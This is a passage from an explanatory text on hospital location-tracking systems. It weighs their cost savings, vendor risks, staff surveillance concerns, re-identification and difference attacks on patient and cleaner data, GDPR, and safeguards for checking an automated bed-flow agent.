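Equipment and testing both cost money, but Kamel Boulos and Berry give an example of a location system that pays for itself. A hospital plans to buy 600 infusion pumps at £3,250 each, but needs only 530 once staff can find the ones they have. It saves £227,500 on pumps and spends £97,000 on the location system, for a net saving of £130,500. A hospital that bought the system for this reason could also use it to check the flow agent at little extra cost.

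The example is hypothetical, and Berry runs a company that sells these systems. The result also depends on the hospital's size. The system costs as much as about 30 pumps. If it saved the same share of pumps, 70 in every 600, a hospital would have to be planning to buy about 256 to break even. A small hospital planning to buy 60 would save 7, worth £22,750. It would need fewer receivers, but software and installation costs probably wouldn't fall in proportion. A system that locates pumps to the nearest ward may also be no use for timing when a patient leaves her room.

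Small buyers are also more exposed if a vendor fails. In 2012, Kamel Boulos and Berry advised hospitals to insist on open standards and to plan for replacement hardware and software support. They also recommended checking a vendor's references carefully, because Berry knew of a company that advertised several references but had never installed a system.

A hospital with only one usable independent source can find mismatches with the agent's records, but often can't tell which record is wrong. Occasional observation helps, and so do headcounts, which need no equipment. The hospital can also put its few receivers where they will resolve the most mismatches, such as at the exit from the emergency department. Where none of this is practical, it can have the agent propose departures for a nurse to confirm, and leave bed turnaround out of the agent's targets. Confirming departures takes up some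 of the staff time the agent was meant to save.

### Tags that follow people

The London nurses who refused to wear badges had good reason to want a way to call for help, since attacks or verbal abuse happened almost daily, according to Kamel Boulos and Berry. Kamel Boulos and Berry conclude that hospitals should educate users and address their privacy concerns. But the nurses may have already understood the system. If so, it would have been better to stop managers from using it to time how quickly they answered calls.

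Worries about monitoring can fade. A charge nurse told Vezyridis and Timmons that the emergency department's software seemed like "a big brother tool" in the early days, but became useful for seeing where problems lay. She said her view changed when "you become one of the people that are managing things". Cleaners and porters may never have that role, so their worries may not fade.

Staff and their unions can fairly object that a hospital would be tracking low-paid workers to check a piece of software. Once the data exist, a manager can use them to time breaks or compare cleaners' speeds. Badge data can also protect workers, but only if they can see the data and use them in a dispute. In the cleaning example, the agent waited 25 minutes before requesting a cleaner, and without independent records the cleaners might have taken the blame for the idle bed.

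Removing names doesn't make the records anonymous. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (Elkoumy, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small hospital log that lists patients by number. Someone who knows that Alice is 32 and visited that week can find the only 32-year-old in the log and read her diagnosis. A rare sequence of events can also identify a patient. So could a location record, if someone saw the patient leave Room 12 at 14:21. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, information is personal data if it relates to someone who can be identified, even indirectly, so a hospital should assume that its stored location pings are personal data.

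Averages can give people away too. Suppose a report shows that 20 cleaning jobs took an average of 54 minutes, and that the 16 jobs outside Tuesday night averaged 50. The four on Tuesday night must have averaged

(20 × 54 − 16 × 50) ÷ 4 = 70 minutes.

If only one cleaner works on Tuesday nights, the report discloses how fast she works. Elkoumy and colleagues call this a difference attack. A hospital can make it harder by not reporting on very small groups.

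A written agreement with staff should limit use of the data to checking the agent, finding faults in the system and answering calls for help. It should rule out routine performance management and say who decides whether evidence of serious harm to a patient justifies an exception. The hospital can often avoid tracking individual staff, for example by recording that a cleaner's badge entered the room without storing whose it was. For patients, one department can hold the location data and another the list linking tags to names, with a log of every time someone joins the two.

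Deleting data early protects people best, but ECAT and later changes to the derivation rules may require a hospital to keep patients' pings for years. ECAT doesn't use staff pings, so the hospital could delete those once it has closed the month's scores and any disputes, although it then couldn't recalculate old cleaning times. Patients should be able to decline a tag without affecting their care. If they decline, their departures count as not observed unless another source recorded them.
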